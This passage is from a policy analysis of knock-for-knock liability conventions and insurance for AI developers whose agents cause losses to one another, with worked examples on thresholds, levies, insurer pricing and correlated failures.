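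The evidence that reputation keeps offshore firms careful is mixed. During a boycott in the 1990s, Shell's sales in Germany fell by 30%, but drilling contractors don't sell petrol to the public, so a boycott would barely affect them. Investors don't seem to add much of a penalty either. Allowing for a general fall in share prices, BP lost about $38 billion in market value in the six weeks after the blowout, close to the $40.9 billion it later estimated the spill had cost by the end of 2010. If investors had also expected BP to lose a lot of future business, its value should have fallen further. Cohen and colleagues report that most studies of other environmental accidents found the same thing.

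British offshore experience suggests that knock-for-knock is at least compatible with better safety. After Piper Alpha, the government required each offshore operator to show regulators how it would control major hazards. Reported oil and gas leaks have since fallen a long way, while knock-for-knock spread to hundreds more contractors through the industry's mutual deed. The regulations, better equipment and the memory of the disaster all probably contributed. The leak figures cannot show whether safety would have improved faster under another liability rule.

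### Did liability rules reduce payment fraud?

No-fault legislators reduced liability, whereas card networks and British regulators increased it for some firms. If firms respond to liability, this increase should have reduced fraud.

American shops responded to the 2015 chip rule, which made them liable for counterfeit fraud if they couldn't read a customer's chip. Visa counted fewer than 400,000 shops that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and more than three million by the end of 2018. At shops that had switched to accepting chip cards, the value of counterfeit fraud was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015.

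That figure overstates what the rule achieved. Criminals with counterfeit cards could go to shops that still used the magnetic stripe, or to petrol pumps, which the networks exempted until 2021. Many also moved online, where a chip doesn't help. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, estimated card fraud in the first full year of the rule:

| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
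| In person | $3.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Online and other remote purchases | $3.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Total | $7.1 billion | $7.5 billion |

In-person fraud fell by about $0.8 billion, but remote fraud rose by $1.2 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so some of that rise would have happened without the chip rule. Banks were also sending out millions of chip cards, which didn't help unless shops had new terminals. The rule seems to have worked well against counterfeit cards, but there is no good evidence that it reduced card fraud overall.

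A similar shift could happen with AI agents. If sellers began to check buyers' spending limits, attackers would have more reason to trick buying agents into bad purchases within those limits.

The British rule on scams is newer, and its effects are harder to see. Before October 2024, many large banks already reimbursed victims under a voluntary code, but the firm that received the money usually contributed little. The equal split gave that firm a much stronger reason to find and close accounts that criminals were using.

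In the rule's first three months, the victims it covered got back 86% of the money they had lost, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Across all such scams in 2023, including many that the rule wouldn't cover, victims recovered 62%.

It is less clear that the rule prevented scams. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded about 232,000 cases in 2023 and 186,000 in 2024, a fall of 20%. But the rule was in force for less than three months of 2024, so most of that fall must have had other causes, unless firms had improved their controls in advance. Losses fell by only 2%, to £451 million. In the first half of 2025, cases fell again compared with a year earlier, but losses rose 12%, mainly because of investment scams.

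Some criminals may have switched methods here as well. Losses from stolen card details used for remote purchases rose by 11% in 2024, to about £400 million. Over the same period, banks also introduced new checks on payees' names and more warnings to customers. The effect of the equal split is hard to estimate without a similar country that kept the old rule for comparison.

### How much of this applies to AI developers?

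Drivers have reasons besides liability to be careful. They can die in a crash or damage their car, and they face police and speed limits. Developers run no physical risk, so if drivers became even slightly less careful when their liability fell, developers might react more strongly.

Companies also tend to respond to costs more systematically than drivers do. Few drivers could say how their state's liability law would affect them, but a developer's lawyers and accountants can estimate how much a convention would save it and adjust the safety budget. American shops bought new terminals quickly, which fits this view. But Cohen and colleagues warn that managers with bonuses for short-term profit may neglect safety even when an accident would cost shareholders a great deal. A developer whose staff earn bonuses for releasing models on time could have the same problem under any liability rule.

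A full knock-for-knock convention would remove more liability than American no-fault laws did. Those laws left drivers liable for damaged cars and the worst injuries, but the convention could end every claim between signatories over their own losses. This is another reason to think its effect could be larger than 6%.

There is one good reason to expect a smaller effect from a convention between AI developers. Before no-fault car insurance, injured people regularly claimed against careless drivers and were paid by the drivers' insurers. Developers seem to pay each other little at present, as after the Hugging Face intrusion, so a convention would remove less liability. If courts began to award large sums for such events, the convention would weaken incentives to prevent them much more.

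Mistakes can also spread more widely in software than in driving, because a developer may supply the same model to thousands of operators. If its agents place 10 million orders a day and a flaw causes a serious error in one order out of 100,000, there will be 100 serious errors a day until someone notices. A small reduction in testing could therefore do far more damage than a small reduction in one driver's attention. But because every copy has the same flaw, the developer can spot the pattern quickly and fix them all with one update, which isn't possible with bad drivers.

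This also makes it difficult to learn from experience. Suppose a group of developers signed a convention, nothing else changed, and incidents rose by 6%. If incidents happened independently, the group would need roughly 2,200 incidents before the change and slightly more afterwards to distinguish the rise from chance. If a single flaw caused hundreds of them at once, it would need many more. Most of the public record so far comes from two events in 2026. Models also change so often that the agents in the second period would hardly be the same as those in the first. Unless the signatories also counted minor incidents and near misses, they could weaken safety for years without seeing it in their figures.

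## How can a convention preserve safety incentives?

A convention can leave firms to bear their own small losses, where an inquiry would cost more than it was worth, and still charge a firm whose agents repeatedly harm others.

### Where should knock-for-knock stop?

The simplest repair is a threshold under which each firm bears, for example, the first $250,000 of its own loss in any incident, and the firms divide the rest by fault. In the invented case, A bears $250,000 of its $600,000 loss and 25% of the remaining $350,000. B bears the other 75% and all of its own $200,000 loss. In the table, the firms also divide the haulier's $100,000 by fault.

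| Rule for own losses | Firm A bears | Firm B bears |
|---|---|---|
| Knock-for-knock without limit | $625,000 | $275,000 |
| Knock-for-knock for the first $250,000 | $362,500 | $537,500 |
| Everything by fault | $225,000 | $675,000 |

A threshold works best if a few large incidents cause most of the harm. Most incidents then need no inquiry, but a careless firm still pays for the worst ones. The drawback is that every firm has to keep full logs, because nobody knows in advance which incident will be large.

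When a loss exceeds the convention's threshold, the convention should divide only the excess according to fault. Dividing the whole loss would give a firm just below the threshold a strong reason to exaggerate. Suppose the threshold is $250,000 and a firm that lost $240,000 claims another $20,000 of damage. If the other side is 75% at fault, the firm would recover $195,000 instead of nothing. If only the excess is divided, it would recover $7,500.

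The convention also has to define what counts as a single incident. A flaw that causes 400 losses of $50,000 does $20 million of damage, yet every loss is below the threshold. Insurers have fought over this question for years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. It suggests that AI insurance policies should specify what unites a group of losses, such as one bad dataset. A convention could likewise add together all losses from the same flaw.

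Liability for losses to outsiders should still depend on fault, so that careless firms pay for them, though the firms should split small claims equally. The fault rule achieves nothing when the outsider has no legal claim, as may be true of the haulier, but the signatories could still record such losses and count them against the firms involved.

### Should firms keep part of the risk themselves?

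Under the threshold rule, B owes A $262,500. If B's insurer pays all of it, the loss costs B money only when its premium goes up. The convention could require B to pay 10% ($26,250) itself and forbid it from insuring that part.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that even a small retained share can change behaviour a good deal, because people don't adjust their care in strict proportion to their cover. The paper is responding to some insurance scholars who dismiss retained shares as the absence of insurance. Its argument seems plausible for a company too, if a manager has to explain the payment.

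Paying ten per cent of a $100 million claim could bankrupt a start-up, so the convention would need a cap, perhaps a percentage of yearly revenue. Many large firms own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, and might use it to get round the rule. Paying a claim through a captive still costs the group money, but the captive can pass the risk on to outside reinsurers, so the ban would have to cover that reinsurance as well.

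### What should a firm have to do to join?

Entry requirements preserve safety incentives for developers that couldn't pay a large claim. A start-up with few assets has little to fear from such a claim, but it may have to pass a test before anyone will trade with it.

A convention could borrow an existing standard, though these differ a lot. Trout and colleagues compare how four of them treat false statements that a model makes up:

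- **ISO 42001**, from the International Organization for Standardization, doesn't mention the problem. It asks firms to define and document their own checks.
- **NIST's AI Risk Management Framework** names the problem and recommends safeguards, but it is voluntary.
- **STAR for AI**, from the Cloud Security Alliance, has a general control for invalid outputs.
- **AIUC-1** requires particular safeguards and a pass in outside tests.

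An arbitrator could apply AIUC-1 most easily. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which owns it, revises it every quarter, whereas the ISO standard will probably change about every five years. But the company employs three of the paper's authors, including Trout, as the paper discloses. Adopting its standard would also give this private company a good deal of power over who could join the convention.

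Tests of single agents would also miss the incidents between agents that a convention is meant to cover. Trout and colleagues note that testers overwhelmingly attack one agent at a time, and guess that at most fifty people in the world study failures between agents full-time. An entry test could make each applicant's agent trade with a fixed set of reference agents that confirm late, send malformed orders or issue stop messages. The test would delay entry, and it would create a risk under competition law if incumbents made it too hard for newcomers to pass.

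### When should the others suspend a member?

Suspension punishes a firm that passed the entry test and then became careless. The suspended firm should keep its obligations to other members but lose its protection, so that they can sue it over their own losses. If suspension also ended its obligations, a firm could escape them by behaving badly.

Counting incidents is a crude way to find such firms. For example, a rule might suspend any firm with five or more serious incidents in a year. If incidents are independent and a typical firm averages two a year, about 5% of typical firms would be suspended through bad luck. The rule would also miss most firms that are twice as dangerous, because only 37% of them would reach five. A longer record would separate the two groups better, but by then the developer might have replaced the model.

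The threat of suspension is also less believable against a large developer, because suspending one that supplied a third of all agents would disrupt every member that traded with those agents.

### Could each firm pay into a common fund?

Shavell's proposal would make each firm pay the state the other side's full loss. A milder version would charge each firm 20% of that loss and put the money in a fund that the signatories own. A would pay $40,000 and B $120,000, and nobody would have to establish fault. A firm whose own-loss share was 0.04 would then bear about 23% of the harm it could prevent (0.04 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.232).

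The fund could pay outsiders when a member is bankrupt. It shouldn't return each firm's money to that firm, since that would cancel the safety incentive. The fund would also give A and B a joint reason to hide the incident, since hiding it would be worth $160,000 to them together.

Funds that charge everyone the same rate are much worse at preserving safety incentives. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that such funds create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance and make sense only alongside strict regulation.

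### A yearly levy, with numbers

A levy can instead depend on each firm's record. In this invented scheme, firms bear their own losses up to the $250,000 threshold. Once a year, the convention counts the incidents below the threshold that involved each firm's agents, regardless of fault. It compares that count with the number expected from the rate for other firms' agents doing similar work. A firm pays $21,000 for each incident above the expected number and receives $21,000 for each one below it.

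A hypothetical firm handles 100 million transactions a year. Similar agents have three incidents per million transactions, so the firm's expected number of incidents is 300 a year. As in the earlier example, if the firm spends x million dollars on care, the expected harm is 100/x million dollars. The firm's own-loss share is 0.04, and an average incident does $100,000 of damage.

| Firm spends on care | Incidents | Own losses | Levy | Firm's total cost | Care plus everyone's losses |
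|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | 500 | $2.0m | pays $4.2m | $8.2m | $52m |
| $5m | 200 | $0.8m | receives $2.1m | $3.7m | $25m |
| $10m | 100 | $0.4m | receives $4.2m | $6.2m | $20m |

The levy adds 21% of the average loss to the 4% that the firm already bears, so the firm's effective share is 25%. This raises the firm's best level of spending from $2 million to $5 million, and spending $5 million prevents $30 million of harm.

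Each firm's expected number comes only from other firms' records, so a firm can't change its own. If every firm improved equally, the refunds would disappear, but any firm that then got worse would still have to pay.

A levy of $96,000 per incident would restore the full incentive in this example. It would also make concealing incidents far more profitable, and charge a blameless firm the full amount each time a partner's agent malfunctioned.

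### How could firms defeat the levy?

Firms have an incentive not to report incidents. Under knock-for-knock, a victim with a small loss gains nothing by reporting it, and here a report would add $21,000 to the victim's own bill. If both firms in an incident stay silent, they save $42,000 between them. If the firm in the example reported only half of its incidents, its effective share would fall to 0.145 and it would spend about $3.8 million on care. If every other firm reported only half of its incidents, the expected number would drop from 300 to 150, and an honest firm that reported 300 would owe $3.15 million.

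The convention could waive the charge for a firm that reports and double it for a partner that stays silent. Each firm would then worry that the other might report first. Audits would also help, but if they found only one hidden incident in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $210,000 to make hiding unprofitable.

A firm can reduce its incidents by choosing its partners. Suppose half of the careless firm's 500 incidents involve new and little-known agents, which account for a tenth of its transactions. If it refuses to deal with them, it has 250 incidents against an expected 270. It then receives $420,000 instead of paying $4.2 million, although its own agents are no safer. Some avoidance is useful because dangerous agents lose business, but careful newcomers would lose business too. The comparison should therefore use firms with a similar mix of partners.

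The careless firm could benefit by inflating its number of transactions. If it doubled its total with millions of one-cent orders, its expected number of incidents would rise to 600. It would then receive $2.1 million for the same 500 incidents. Counting transactions by value would make this inflation more expensive.

Comparing firms with each other doesn't reveal a decline in safety that they all share. If every developer rushed its releases, the average would rise and nobody would owe more, so the convention would also need some fixed targets.

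### What can insurers add?

Insurers can measure how likely an agent is to fail before it does. Trout and colleagues propose a premium that starts with the cost of a typical failure, its probability and the amount of work the agents do. The insurer then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the chance of many claims at once, and divides the result by one minus its profit margin.

For example, if the average error costs $2,000 and one task in 100,000 goes wrong, 50 million tasks would produce $1 million of losses. With a 20% surcharge for a risky industry and a 20% profit margin, the premium would be $1.5 million. An agent that failed half as often would cost $750,000 to insure.

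Such a price can be based on tests as well as past claims. Tests under normal conditions estimate how often an agent fails, and deliberate attacks show how bad a failure could be. Testing matters because the model that caused a claim may no longer be in use when the claim arrives.

The paper also recommends a thorough audit at the start, new tests every quarter and a full audit every year. Customers would get time to fix problems before their premiums rose. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security.

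Claims data can lead to safer practice if insurers pool it. In the United States, malpractice insurers and anaesthetists have collected claims records since rising premiums alarmed the profession in the 1970s. Doctors who followed the resulting advice paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other medical advances presumably contributed.

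An insurer that covers only A's own losses has no reason to care what A's agents do to B. But if it also covers B, it pays for both. An insurer that covers a fraction m of A's potential victims, as well as A, bears a share of the harm equal to

s + m(1 − s)

where s is A's own-loss share. If s is 0.04 and the insurer covers 40% of the other firms, its share is about 0.42. If one insurer covers every signatory's losses, its share is 1. It would then gain from charging A for all the harm that A could prevent, even though A and B had given up their claims against each other.

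### Can an insurer price an agent from its logs?

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to price agents from traces, the records of each step an agent takes. Their method scores every action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it occurs in the task and how clearly any loss could be blamed on it. Reading a file adds no risk because there is nothing to undo.

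The method then estimates the expected claim:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a claim for a $110,000 loss, and the trace scores 0.8 for how well it ties the loss to the agent. If the customer's retained share is 10% and the policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $200,000 limit, the expected claim is $1,440.

The researchers simulated 25,000 tasks for four kinds of customer. When they charged every customer of a product the same price, the average error was $17,700 per task, compared with $569 when they based prices on the customer, the task and the trace. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. In the simulation, low-risk customers then left and the price for everyone else rose.

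The $569 figure is less impressive than it seems. No insurer has published enough claims to provide real losses, so the researchers calculated losses from the traces using their own rules. A price based on the same information was bound to come close to those losses. An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 labels, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

A second experiment used 1,000 real traces from coding agents. Accurate prices alone didn't reduce losses, but when the system stopped risky actions for review, the average estimated loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. It reviewed 18.8% of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers needed to check 51.3% for the same protection. This is the more useful result for a convention because it suggests a firm could concentrate its checks on the few actions that are hard to undo.

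The score predicts failure only modestly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.637 at picking out failed coding tasks, against 0.676 for a neural network that is harder to explain to a customer. The method also applies only to agents with a fixed kind of task and limited permissions, and it prices one customer's agent at a time. A trace from A's buying agent wouldn't show how B's selling agent was about to respond.

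### What cover could firms buy in 2026?

Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI. Insurers call any cover for AI under these policies "silent cover". Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, so insurers and policyholders hadn't agreed on a price for it.

Insurers have begun to remove coverage for generative AI from general liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that insurers asked for standard wording. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes model policies for the industry, supplied optional exclusions for use from January 2026. The broadest form that Verisk describes in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) removes coverage for bodily injury,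 property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, when they arise from generative AI. A lawyer told the magazine that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

The standard definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create text, images or code, including agents built on language models. A general liability exclusion using this definition would change little for A, because those policies rarely cover purely financial losses anyway. Professional liability policies often do cover such losses, so exclusions in them could matter more to B. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through both kinds of policy and that most customers hadn't checked.

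Fenwick, a law firm, compares this to the early history of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded hacking from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for it. Separate cover for AI is already appearing:

- In September, Beazley added wording to its cyber policy to clarify how it treats AI-related attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026).
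- CFC put explicit AI cover into its intellectual property policy the same month, as McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, reported.
- In October, a start-up called Harbor raised $10 million. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that it wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk.
- Cowbell launched a separate policy for small firms' agents in November, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*.

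The largest limits on dedicated policies were about $50 million in July. Trout and colleagues say the biggest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much, and call existing products expensive and often narrow. They think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, tests and policy wording, though this is more a goal than a forecast.

### Should a convention rely on insurers?

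Insurers lose money when their customers cause harm, so they have a reason to prevent it that an ordinary auditor lacks. They have also priced new risks well in the past. In the early years of nuclear power, insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, while a US government report estimated one per 20,000. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found the insurers' figure roughly right.

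Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. Even when a business has it, it covers only 28% of the losses from an average breach. Trout and colleagues argue that good cyber insurers still reduce harm. In a German survey, insured firms' losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. But firms that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with, so we can't tell from the survey how much the insurers contributed.

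*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that, in studies of pollution, insurance seems to reduce rare, severe accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increases frequent small ones. Insurers put much more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones. This suggests that a convention could rely on insurers to watch for the large losses above the threshold and on the levy to deal with the small ones below it.

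The article also describes the worst failure, in which a liability insurer saves money by making harm difficult to prove instead of preventing it. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who keep damaging findings out of reports. Insurers have less to gain from this under clear or strict liability, and possibly under knock-for-knock for small losses.

Competition can also discourage insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer pays to make a customer's agents safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price and take the benefit. A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, avoids this if it covers the whole industry. Its members also understand the technology and have reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect each other's plants, and a mutual gave discounts for good results.

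The article proposes a similar mutual for a few leading AI developers. Governments would require each developer to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes and wouldn't let it use its own captive insurer. If the developers failed to form a mutual, the state could make insurers provide the cover jointly. Insurers told Trout, who wrote the article, that even a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

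An independent body should write the convention's conduct rules for agents, even if the developers' mutual insurer supplies the data. Where liability depends on negligence, a single insurer can reduce claims by keeping the accepted standard of care low. If the mutual wrote the rules, it could save money by making them easy to follow.

### Why could one flaw empty the pool?

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because members then rarely have large losses in the same year. But AI agents often share components. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use through paid APIs, and that three provide about 60% of cloud computing. Different firms' agents could therefore fail at the same time.

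Suppose each member of a pool claims $1 million in a normal year. Once in a hundred years, on average, a shared flaw makes every member claim $50 million. The average claim is $1.49 million a year, so the pool charges each member that amount.

| Members | Premiums in a year | Claims in a normal year | Claims after a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $37 million | $25 million | $1.25 billion |
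| 100 | $149 million | $100 million | $5 billion |

Adding members doesn't help, because claims grow as fast as premiums. Xu and colleagues give the general result. As a pool grows, the variance of its average claim approaches

q(1 − q)d²

where q is the chance of a shared failure and d is the difference between an average claim in a bad year and in a normal one. The number of members doesn't appear in the formula. Here the standard deviation stays near $4.9 million per member. If the same $50 million losses struck members independently, it would be about a tenth of that in a pool of 100.

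The pool could save its surplus from normal years, but it would need about 99 such years to cover one shared failure, so it has to hold extra capital from the start. Xu and colleagues added a charge for extreme losses to their simulated premiums. With the largest charge, the share of cases in which premiums covered claims and costs rose from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

Many insurers avoid the problem by excluding failures of the underlying model, which leaves their customers without cover for the event they can do least about. Limiting what the pool pays for any one flaw solves only part of the problem, because with a limit of $100 million, the 25 members would get back only 8% of their losses.

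Other industries divide such losses into layers. For American nuclear accidents, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the industry collectively covers roughly the next $13 billion, and the government provides a backstop beyond that. AI developers could set up the first two layers themselves, but only a legislature could provide the third.

A convention can also limit damage during an incident. Trout and colleagues suggest circuit breakers that slow or isolate large groups of agents when they behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. If each member's $50 million loss built up evenly over ten days, requiring every member to stop the faulty model within one day would cut the 25 members' total claims from $1.25 billion to $125 million. That is still more than three years of premiums, but a modest reserve could cover it.
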